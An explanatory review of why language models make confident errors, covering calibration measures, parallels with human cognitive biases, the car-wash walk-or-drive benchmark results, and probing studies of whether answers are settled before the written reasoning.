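# Cognitive biases behind confident errors in language model reasoning

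## What a confident error is and which human biases it resembles

A confident error is a wrong answer that a language model states, or internally rates, as very likely right. Opper's *is there such thing as a seahorse emoji*, which compares five models' answers to that question, includes an example. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 answered that the emoji "definitively exists" and gave a number for it in Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character. No such emoji exists, and the number belongs to the seal emoji. The other four models answered no.

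People make this mistake too. Heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes online discussions in which some users seemed very sure that the emoji had once existed. Psychologists have long studied errors of this sort, in which people settle on an answer before the evidence supports it or believe a statement because it is easy to read. Language models' confident errors look similar, and researchers are now testing whether they have the same causes and whether the same remedies reduce them.

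A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement by a model. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) counts a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. Confidence matters because a wrong answer that expresses no uncertainty gives the reader no cue to check it. A model that abstains, for example by writing "I don't know", also leaves the question unanswered, but it does not mislead the reader.

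### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. The software can pick the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less likely tokens.

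The probability of a whole answer $a$ to a question $q$ is the product of the probabilities of its $n$ tokens:

$$P(a \mid q) = P(a_1 \mid q) \times P(a_2 \mid q, a_1) \times \dots \times P(a_n \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

Here $a_1$ is the first token of the answer, $a_2$ is the second, and so on. The probability of each token depends on the question and the tokens before it. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36. Long answers score low on this measure just because they are long, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which is about 0.71 here.

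The procedure does not check the answer against facts. A high probability means that a token is a likely continuation, given the model's training and the text so far. The basic procedure also does not delete anything, so a wrong token becomes part of the text from which the model computes everything that follows, and the model can only correct it by writing more. ChatGPT's replies about the seahorse, which heise online describes as full of confusion and assorted emojis, show such corrections.

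A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. It helps because the model can use the intermediate results it has written. To multiply 17 by 24, a model can write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, which leaves only an easy addition. In thinking mode, a model writes a long chain. Some models let the user switch this mode on and off, so researchers can compare the same model with and without it, as Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) did with Qwen3 models in *Failing to Falsify*. A longer chain gives a model more chances to catch a mistake, but also to build on one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that an overconfident error early in a chain often leads to a wrong final answer.

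### Three kinds of confidence

Researchers use "confidence" for at least three measurements, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts earlier work by these measurements. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to its answer, as in the formula above. Output consistency is how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Stated confidence is the model's estimate of its chance of being right, given in words or numbers, such as "I am 80% sure".

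Token probability, output consistency and stated confidence can differ widely for the same answer. As an invented example, suppose someone asks a model for the birth year of an obscure painter, and the model treats each year as one token. It assigns 40% to 1871, 35% to 1874 and 25% to 1868. Under greedy decoding, it answers 1871 every time. If the user then asks how sure it is, it may well write "95%", because people who answer such questions tend to sound sure. The answer has a token probability of 0.40, an output consistency of 1.0 and a stated confidence of 0.95. If the model sampled its answers instead, the consistency would drop to about 0.40, matching the token probability.

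Real models diverge in much the same way. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for it, whether they are right or wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares output consistency and stated confidence in GPT-4.1-mini. On 50 hard science questions, their rank correlations with correctness were 0.31 and 0.21, a difference well within the margin of error for so few questions. On 50 competition mathematics problems, the model got almost nothing right, yet its stated confidence averaged 0.92 on the only three problems where its reply contained a usable rating.

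A claim that a model "was confident" means little unless the reader knows which measure of confidence the researchers used and how they took it, because even a single measure can change with the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had already given and changed only the text before them. The answers' mean token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The ranking of the answers also changed, and the probability that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one rose from 0.568, little better than chance, to 0.757. Stated confidence scored 0.702, so it looked like a better guide to correctness than token probability after the bare question and a worse one after the original prompt.

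### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Because calibration describes many answers together, it does not show which individual answers are wrong. A model can also be well calibrated and still know very little.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers. Take ten invented answers in two confidence groups:

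| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 3 | 50% | 0.45 |
| 60% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.15 |

Each gap counts in proportion to the size of its group:

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{6}{10} \times 0.45 + \frac{4}{10} \times 0.15 = 0.27 + 0.06 = 0.33$$

The model is overconfident in the upper group and underconfident in the lower one. ECE adds the sizes of the two gaps, so they do not cancel. Of the four wrong answers, only the three given at 95% confidence are confident errors; the fourth was given at 60%.

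If the model in this example had given all ten answers 60% confidence, its ECE would be zero, because six of the ten are right, but its confidence would no longer help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. ECE also depends on the boundaries the researcher sets between groups, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that papers rarely justify this choice. A model with a low ECE can therefore still make some confident errors, so it makes sense to count those directly.

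In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five pairs of open models on 22,267 factual questions and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers with a mean token probability of at least 0.95. Each pair consisted of a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and an assistant made from it by further training, called post-training. The base models each made between 38 and 104 confident errors, and the assistants between 560 and 2,061. In the Mistral-Nemo-12B pair, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.017 for the base model and 0.264 for the assistant.

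As Kim and Kang's result suggests, the chat format caused part of the increase, but not all of it. When Huang and colleagues gave three assistants the same bare prompts as the base models, the assistants still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many confident errors. The team also sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced a confident error. In 68.4% of cases, the assistant kept giving the same false name, so a user who asks again as a check will often get the same wrong answer.

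These models have 7 to 14 billion parameters and are far weaker than the leading systems, but overconfidence persists in the leading systems too. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), every model asked to spot hallucinations was overconfident on average, and two GPT-6 models were clearly more overconfident than the rest.

People, too, are generally more confident in their judgments than they are accurate, according to *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson's (1998) review of the psychological research. Weather forecasters are a partial exception, perhaps because they find out quickly and constantly whether they were right. Nickerson accepts that some of the measured overconfidence arises because experimenters choose too many questions on which the usual cues mislead. Tests of language models that consist largely of trick questions may overstate the models' overconfidence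 in the same way.

### The human biases

Premature commitment means settling on an answer before the evidence or reasoning supports it. It is close to the need for closure in psychology, which *Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) describes as a desire for definite knowledge on some issue. People with this need tend to reach an answer as soon as possible ("seizing") and keep it for as long as possible ("freezing").

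Nickerson describes two experiments that show the effect. Peterson and DuCharme (1967) had people watch coloured chips being drawn from one of two urns and estimate which urn it was. The first 30 draws favoured one urn and the next 30 favoured the other, so the evidence was exactly balanced at the end. Participants still leaned towards the urn the early draws had suggested. Bruner and Potter (1964) showed people a badly blurred picture and sharpened it step by step. Those who had guessed what it was from the blur kept their guess even when the picture was clear enough for someone seeing it for the first time to recognise.

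Something similar can happen in a chain of thought. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) tracks a model's confidence in its final answer after each step of reasoning. When the model relies on a shortcut, its confidence tends to be high from the first steps, and the rest of the text justifies an answer it has already chosen.

Confirmation bias means testing or interpreting evidence in ways that support one's current hypothesis rather than refute it. Nickerson stresses that people usually do this unwittingly, unlike a lawyer who builds a case on purpose. It also occurs when people have no stake in the outcome, as when they try to guess the rule behind a series of numbers. This unmotivated form is the natural one to look for in a language model, since it doesn't require a wish to be right.

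One ingredient of the bias has a precise form. Evidence $D$ bears on a hypothesis $H$ through the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{p(D \mid H)}{p(D \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose that 90% of patients with influenza have a fever, and so do 90% of the patients who might be mistaken for them. The ratio of the two rates is 1, so a fever doesn't help the doctor tell the groups apart. A doctor who considers only the first rate sees a 90% match and becomes more confident that the patient has influenza. Nickerson reports that people often ignore how likely the evidence would be if their hypothesis were false. He also mentions an account in which this directly contributes to overconfidence, because once people have a tentative answer, they search their memory for support and do not consider the alternatives.

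Fluency bias is the tendency to judge text true or good because it is easy to process, familiar or probable. In the classic 1977 study, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino gave students lists of sixty plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Twenty statements appeared every time. Their average truth rating on a seven-point scale rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while ratings of the other statements stayed level. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

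The effect is well supported but modest. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they found that repetition raised judged truth by 0.37 standard deviations. The cause is less settled. The dominant explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people misread this ease, called fluency, as a sign of truth. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, add that the habit has a basis, because fluency and truth often go together in everyday life. Another explanation, which could be true alongside the first, is that repetition strengthens the links between ideas in memory. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth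 effect* reports mixed results from other ways of making text easier to read, such as changing the visual contrast, which leaves the fluency explanation less certain.

### Three senses in which a model could share a bias

A model's error can resemble a human bias in its behaviour, its cause or its response to remedies, and evidence for one of these resemblances is not evidence for the others. For example, a doctor who sticks to a first diagnosis despite later findings may be anchoring (giving too much weight to an initial piece of information) or showing confirmation bias. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, argue that the two look alike from outside but come from different processes and call for different training. If behaviour is weak evidence of which bias a doctor has, it is even weaker evidence of what causes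 a similar error in a model.

Similarity in behaviour is the easiest kind to test. Researchers give a model a task that people get wrong and see whether it errs in the same direction. Often it does not. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested four model families on 30 short scenarios covering six classic biases, including confirmation bias. Only anchoring appeared in the same direction as in humans, and its effect was very large.

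It is harder to establish whether the model's error has the same cause as the human one. *llms and the seahorse emoji*, on duncan.dev, quotes the programmer Theia Vogel, who offers two possible explanations for the belief that a seahorse emoji exists. Models may have picked it up from the many people in their training data who hold it, or models and people may both have generalised from the other sea animals that do have emojis. In the first case the model repeats a human error, and in the second it makes the error in a way that resembles how people make it. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the models' answers alone.

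To find causes, researchers study the model's internal activity. They can train a probe, a small classifier that reads information, such as the coming answer, from that activity. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the information is present in the activity, although the model may not use it. Researchers can also steer the model by changing its activity along a chosen direction while it runs, for instance by adding the average difference between its activity on two kinds of text. If the answers change, this is evidence that the direction influences them.

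Researchers can test whether a model's errors respond to the same remedies as human biases without examining the model's internals. Jhaveri and colleagues gave models instructions that psychologists had designed to make people look for counterexamples, and the models' confirmation bias fell. This is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence that the human and model biases share a cause, because looking for counterexamples could improve an answer whatever had gone wrong with it. Failed remedies are also informative. If fast, intuitive judgment produces the classic biases, as is commonly thought, longer deliberation should weaken them. Kraishan let models reason for up to 8,192 tokens and found no reliable decline in bias as the reasoning got longer.

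## How an obvious cue overrides an unstated requirement in the car-wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user named Kévin told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and asked whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The post soon reached the forum Hacker News, where it drew 943 comments, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026).

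In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) put the question to each model ten times. Five models were right every time and 33 were never right. The reasons given for the wrong answers were much the same: the distance is short, and walking saves fuel and is better for the environment. Some right answers also had bad reasons. On a first run, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten later runs, it made the same argument but recommended walking every time. Of 10,000 people who had to choose between walking and driving, 71.5% chose driving, the right answer.

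Newer models do better, but unevenly. For *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Horrocks tried a version with a distance of 100 feet in the models' consumer apps in May 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 passed. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 failed with thinking mode off and passed with it on, while GPT-5.4 failed both ways. Qwen3.6-Plus failed in all three of its modes, although a smaller Qwen model passed. Each result is a single reply in a fresh chat, as Horrocks explains in *Methodology*, so chance affects the results. GPT-5, which was right in seven of Wunderlich's ten runs, could have passed or failed a test like this. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving.

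A correct answer to the car-wash question is also hard to interpret, because the question may be in newer models' training data. Similar but less famous questions are a better test. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough study of the problem, asked ten models in July 2026 whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car. On average, they chose driving only 46% of the time.

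### What happens when the distance changes

Li and colleagues first looked at seven open models, whose token probabilities they could read directly. After each question they added the word "Final:" and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

A positive score favours walking. At 100 metres, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six phrasings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2 to 13.8, which means walking was between nine and about a million times as probable as driving. By token probability, most of these errors were very confident.

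The team then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for trips to the car wash and to a coffee shop, where nobody needs to bring a car. If the need to bring the car determined the answer, the car-wash score would stay below zero at every distance. If it were only one consideration among several, the car-wash score would fall with distance in the same way as the coffee-shop score, but from a lower starting point.

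All seven models showed the second pattern. The coffee and car-wash curves correlated at 0.80 to 0.97, and the car-wash curve was lower by 2.0 to 10.1 on average. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored 8.4 for coffee at 10 metres and 4.9 for the car wash. It switched to driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. The purpose of the trip had an effect, but it was far too small. Two more questions, about filling a tank and replacing a flat tyre, gave similar curves.

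GPT-OSS-120B was the only model to prefer driving to the car wash at every distance. Li and colleagues do not attribute this to better reasoning. Its preference for walking was weak even for coffee 10 metres away (0.9), so an ordinary downward shift of 2.5 was enough to produce the right answer. A falling curve is not necessarily a fault, since a model that took full account of the requirement might still favour driving more strongly over longer distances. But other results support the team's reading. The same model answered correctly in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs, and it did badly on similar questions in the team's next test.

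### Which requirements models miss

For that test, Li and colleagues wrote 500 everyday prompts and gave them to 14 models, ten times each. In 142 of the prompts, an obvious cue such as a short distance or a low price points to one option, and an unstated requirement rules it out. The average accuracy on these was 84.2%, but it depended heavily on the kind of requirement:

| Requirement | Example | Average accuracy |
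|---|---|---|
| An object must be present | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| A step or time window must be met | The shop must be open | 81.7% |
| The business must offer the service | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| The means must be able to do the job | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition must hold | A car with a flat tyre is not fit to drive | 93.3% |

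GPT-OSS-120B scored 31.7% on the questions about presence. In 19 scenarios that each came in three versions, accuracy rose as the cue weakened, from 70.0% with a strong cue to 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one. This fits the distance curves.

The set also contained 141 prompts rewritten to remove the requirement, such as one about walking to the car wash to buy a gift card. The obvious option is right for these prompts, but average accuracy was only 73.9%. Some models seemed to choose the cautious option (the one the requirement would make right) whether or not the requirement applied. But the rewritten prompts differed from the originals by ten words on average, so other wording changes could have caused the difference.

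### Why ordinary accuracy flatters cautious models

To remove this doubt, Li and colleagues built 100 matched pairs. In one pair, the only change is from a couch, which is too heavy to carry, to a lamp, which is not. Five people judged each version, and at least four had to agree on the answer. The team fixed the wording of every pair before showing it to a model, then gave the pairs to ten models, seven times each.

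Let $p_A$ be the share of replies that choose the cautious option when the requirement is active, and $p_R$ the share that choose it when the requirement has been removed. Selectivity is the difference:

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A model that always responds to the requirement has $p_A = 1$ and $p_R = 0$, so its selectivity is 1. A model that always answers "drive" has $p_A = 1$ and $p_R = 1$, so its selectivity is 0. A test that contains only questions like the original measures only $p_A$, so it gives both models a perfect score.

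The size of this distortion follows from a short calculation. The fair score for a pair is the average accuracy on its two versions:

$$B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_A + (1 - p_R)\right]$$

Subtracting this from the ordinary score gives

$$p_A - B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_R - (1 - p_A)\right]$$

Here $p_R$ is how often the model applies a requirement that is absent, and $1 - p_A$ is how often it misses one that is present. Ordinary accuracy is therefore too high whenever a model makes the first mistake more often than the second. For the always-drive model, it is too high by 0.5.

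Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option every time the requirement applied ($p_A = 1.00$) and in 18% of replies when it did not ($p_R = 0.18$). Its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. Its average accuracy over both versions is (1.00 + 0.82) / 2 = 0.91, so the ordinary score overstates its selectivity by 0.09. The human raters had a $p_A$ of 0.965 and a $p_R$ of 0.098, which gives a selectivity of 0.867. The raters occasionally missed a requirement, which Opus never did, but they were better at recognising when there was none. The last column of the table gives $p_A$ for the questions about presence alone.

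| | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | $S$ | $p_A$, presence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | |

All ten models scored higher on ordinary accuracy than on the paired measure, and their ranking changed. Opus 4.6 came first on ordinary accuracy but fourth on the paired measure. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the raters. The raters' figure is somewhat too high because the team used their ratings to choose the pairs. The 10,000 people in Wunderlich's test, who played no part in choosing the pairs, did much worse on the original question than the raters did on the pairs.

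A language model can make the same kind of mistake when it grades answers. When Li and colleagues told a GPT-5.4 judge what the hidden requirement was, it marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to the versions without that requirement. A judge that saw only the question, the right answer and the reply made no such mistakes.

### Prompts that help and prompts that do not

Jo's three studies of the car-wash question give conflicting results. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times under each of six prompts. The model failed every time on the bare question, and an instruction to act as an expert adviser did not help. Accuracy rose to 85% when the prompt included STAR, a template from job-interview coaching that asks for the Situation, Task, Action and Result in that order. Adding a user profile instead, which mentioned that the car was in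 the driveway, raised accuracy to only 30%.

Jo attributes the success of the template to its Task line, which was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct replies and about getting the person there in the three wrong ones. Once the requirement is in the text, it can influence the answer that follows.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right in all 100 runs with the template alone. Jo then put the same template inside the much longer prompt of a commercial interview coach. The model was right in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in six with another. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its answer before its reasoning. One reply in a separate trial began "Short answer: Walk", then worked through the template, noted that the car had to be at the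 car wash and ended by recommending driving.

That reply is a clear case of answering too early, but it is not typical. Under the prompt that scored zero, none of the 20 replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. The long prompt seems to have stopped the model from raising the point at all. Jo did not remove the suspect instructions to see whether accuracy recovered. Jo also did not give Sonnet 4.6 the bare question, so it is unclear how much of the perfect score was due to the template.

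The template did not help a small open model. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B with five prompts, with thinking mode on and off. The model recommended walking in 85% to 100% of sampled runs for every combination, and in 100% of those with an adviser role and the template. Jo suggests that the template's Action line commits the model to the wrong answer early. But the same prompt without the template already produced 90% wrong answers, a difference of only two runs in twenty, so the evidence that the template failed to help is stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

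Thinking mode lowered the average share of wrong answers only from 95% to 89%. It had looked more useful at first because Jo had limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, which cut off many chains of thought before they reached an answer. Most of the apparent benefit disappeared when the limit was raised to 4,096 tokens.

None of Jo's experiments included a version in which walking was right. The template may have made Claude take account of the car, as the Task lines suggest, or part of its effect may have been to make Claude more likely to answer "drive" to any such question. Li and colleagues used their matched pairs to test three comparable prompts on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations gave a reliable improvement. Asking DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps raised its selectivity by 0.041. Asking GPT-5.4 to start by listing the necessary conditions made it choose the cautious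 option more often where no requirement applied. A fourth prompt, which asked the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable, cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53 but barely changed its ordinary accuracy.

These results do not directly contradict Jo's. Li and colleagues did not test STAR, and three of their four models already caught more than 90% of the active requirements, while Sonnet 4.5 had missed the one in Jo's question every time. A prompt can help a model that always misses a requirement much more than one that usually catches it. Still, the paired results are a good reason to also test a prompt on questions where the obvious answer is right before calling it a remedy.

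### Association or premature commitment?

As distance increased, the models' preference for walking faded in much the same way for a car wash as for a coffee shop. These distance curves are good evidence that the models learned to associate short distances with walking. But Li and colleagues made the models answer immediately, so the curves cannot show whether a model would settle on an answer too early if it could reason first.

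Premature commitment could explain why a model keeps the wrong answer even when it has room to reason. In one chain of thought, Qwen3-8B compared walking speed, weather and effort, briefly raised the possibility that the car was already near the car wash, did not pursue it, and recommended walking. In Wunderlich's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go into the car wash, but still chose walking. More reasoning can sometimes overcome the first answer, as it did for the GPT models that passed only in thinking mode.

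The two explanations are compatible, because the association supplies an answer and early commitment keeps the model from revising it. The evidence for the association is stronger. Neither explains why models also apply requirements that are absent. A model that recommends driving 50 metres to buy a gift card is not following the distance cue. It may have learned a different shortcut, perhaps from trick questions like the car-wash question.

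In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) call the broader problem salience bias, where prominent but irrelevant details lead a model to start calculating and overlook what the task requires. They wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible to fulfil but full of numbers, such as plans that involve carrying water in a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models tested but avoided the error in only 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5%. The more numbers a request contained, the worse the models did. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the team deliberately kept requests that a strong model had got wrong.

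Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. They retested four models on cases where the models had noticed the problem but complied anyway. When the researchers pointed out the problem or asked about it without the surrounding task, the models responded correctly more than 90% of the time. This supports the argument for those cases, but the test excluded the many replies that never mentioned the problem. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) also attributes errors to surface cues rather than missing knowledge. The best of its eight models scored 80.3% on 100 brainteasers that are easy for people.

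Wu and colleagues also found that two models avoided far more traps when given a short instruction to check whether a task is feasible. But every request in their set is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. The instruction therefore needs the same paired test as the other remedies.

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) uses probes to test whether the internal activity of two open models registers the requirement. It also copies activity from a run whose prompt states the requirement into a run whose prompt does not. It argues from this evidence that the information is present but does not affect the answer, and that prompts cannot fix this. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Sonnet 4.5's rise from 0% to 85%, unless the larger model fails for a different reason.

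### Reading the answer before the model writes it

If a model commits to an answer early, its internal activity might reveal that answer before the text does, as researchers have found with probes on other tasks. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo looked for this in Qwen3-8B with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Jo took 22 of Qwen3-8B's replies, 16 that recommended walking and six that recommended driving, and asked the oracle whether Qwen3-8B was going to say "walk" or "drive".

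The oracle answered "walk" for 15 of the 22 replies (68%) when it was given the model's activity from just before the recommendation. It gave the same answer 17% of the time on activity from unrelated texts, such as recipes and arithmetic. Nearby words do not seem to explain the difference, because the result held in passages that contained both "walk" and "drive".

However, the method is fragile. When Jo asked the oracle an open-ended question about what answer the model was going to give, it was right for only two of the 16 walking replies, even though the activity was taken from the words of the recommendation itself. When the question named the two options, it was right for 11. The oracle also did not answer "walk" significantly more often near the recommendation than at the start of the reply, so there is no clear sign that a commitment to walking builds up during the reply. Jo examined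 only one layer of one small model.

In five of the six driving replies, the oracle output "walk" just before the model wrote "drive". Jo takes this to mean that the model defaults to walking and that longer reasoning occasionally overrides this default late. But the oracle may not be reading the model's decision at all. It could be detecting the association between short trips and walking, which the question itself evokes. Testing longer distances would help separate these explanations, because Qwen3-8B switched to driving at about 200 metres in Li and colleagues' experiment. If the oracle still output "walk" at distances where the model chooses driving, it would be responding to the topic rather than the coming answer.

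## Answers that are settled before the reasoning is written

Jo tried to read Qwen3-8B's recommendation in the car-wash question before the model wrote it. This was a small test of whether a model's answer is already settled while it is still writing its reasons, which other researchers have studied on a larger scale. Their research grew out of a simpler observation about models that gave the answer before the reasons.

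*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. In the first set, the models had to say whether a number was prime, and it always was. In the second, they had to say whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had. In the third, they had to say whether any series of flights from a list of twelve connected two cities, and none did. ChatGPT answered 39.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 16.6%, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

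The first token was "yes" or "no" in 98.4% of ChatGPT's replies and 95.7% of GPT-4's. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, which Zhang and colleagues argue is too little for questions that take several steps to work out. The models then justified every wrong answer. For example, GPT-4 replied that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9,685.

The team next asked each model about its false claims one at a time, in a new session. ChatGPT identified 67% of them as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%. In the version published a year later, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) report 94% for a Llama 2 model. They call the pattern hallucination snowballing. After an early mistake, a model makes further false claims that fit it, including claims it can identify as false when asked about them separately. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because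 every claim was false and a model inclined to answer "no" would have scored well.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question removed all errors about senators and reduced the error rate to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. Some snowballing remained within the chains of thought. Models in thinking mode also write their reasoning first, but they could still settle on an answer early without writing it down. To test for this, researchers need a way to detect an answer before it appears in the text.

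### Three ways to find when an answer is settled

The simplest method is forced answering. Researchers cut the chain of thought at some point, add a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and record what the model writes next. If they do this after every sentence, they can see when the answer stops changing. One drawback is that it makes the model answer when it might otherwise have kept reasoning.

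Researchers can also train a probe to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity at a given point. They usually report its success as an AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "yes" case than to a randomly chosen "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

The remaining method uses the model's own token probabilities and needs no training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, define it precisely for yes-or-no questions. At each token $t$ of the reply, $S_t(\text{yes})$ is the logarithm of the total probability of the phrases that would express "yes" if the model wrote them next, and $S_t(\text{no})$ is the same for "no". As in Li and colleagues' score for walking and driving, the measure is the difference:

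$$\delta_t = S_t(\text{yes}) - S_t(\text{no})$$

If "yes" and "no" are the only options, the probability of "yes" is $1/(1+e^{-\delta_t})$. A $\delta_t$ of 2 gives "yes" a probability of 88%, and −2 gives "no" the same probability.

The answer onset is the first token at which a simple program can tell the answer from the text. The commitment time is the earliest token before the onset that meets three conditions: the favoured answer is the one the model finally gives, $\delta$ is at least 2 in size, and the favoured answer does not change again before the onset. The lead is the distance between the two:

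$$L = \tau_{\text{onset}} - \tau_{\text{commit}}$$

Suppose a model writes "yes" at token 43. Its $\delta$ reaches 2.5 at token 12, drops to −0.4 at token 20, climbs to 2.1 at token 26 and stays positive from then on. The commitment time is 26, because the model still favoured "no" at token 20. The lead is 17 tokens.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured the lead in Qwen3-4B on simple arithmetic questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to write a few lines of working before its answer. In three versions of this task, the mean lead was between 17 and 20 tokens, and replies took 41 to 54 tokens to reach the answer. In a task that compared two sums, the mean lead was 31 of the 37 tokens before the answer. A replication with stricter formatting gave shorter but still positive leads.

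Researchers can calculate the commitment time only once they know the final answer, and the result depends on which phrases they count as "yes" and "no". Zhang, Chen and colleagues do not conclude that the text after the commitment time is mere rationalisation. A stable preference shows which answer the model would probably give, but the remaining reasoning could still confirm that answer or, on another question, overturn it.

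### Predicting the answer before any reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) applied probes even earlier, before the model had written any reasoning. They tested five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on four kinds of two-option question. The probes predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The table gives averages over the five models, along with the change in accuracy when the models reasoned before answering.

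| Task | Example | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy change from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | A soldier at Iwo Jima speaks into an iPhone | 0.996 | +1.2 points |
| Social judgments | Is "keeping things clean" appropriate? | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Sports | Is a sentence about a footballer plausible? | 0.910 | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | Which of three books is leftmost? | 0.748 | +9.7 points |

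On tasks where reasoning barely changed accuracy, the answer was almost perfectly predictable before the reasoning was written. Prediction was weakest for logical deduction, where the models seem to work out much of the answer as they write.

A high AUC does not show that the model has made a decision. The word "iPhone" in a sentence about Iwo Jima is enough to reveal the answer, so a probe could succeed by detecting that something in the question is impossible. Cox and colleagues accept that their probes probably detect general concepts such as "impossible" or "unacceptable" rather than a separate record of the chosen answer.

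To test whether this information affects the answer, the researchers steered the models along the average difference between their activity before "yes" replies and before "no" replies. This often turned right answers into wrong ones. Steering equally strongly in a random direction also changed some answers, because heavy disruption makes a model guess, but it always had less effect.

The reasoning in the steered replies went wrong in two ways. Sometimes the model invented a premise to support the new answer, for instance that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Sometimes the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow. One reply listed limes as the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest. In a random sample of 200 replies, a GPT-5-mini judge classified 47 as having only invented or false premises, 40 as having only a conclusion that did not follow,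 and 108 as having both faults.

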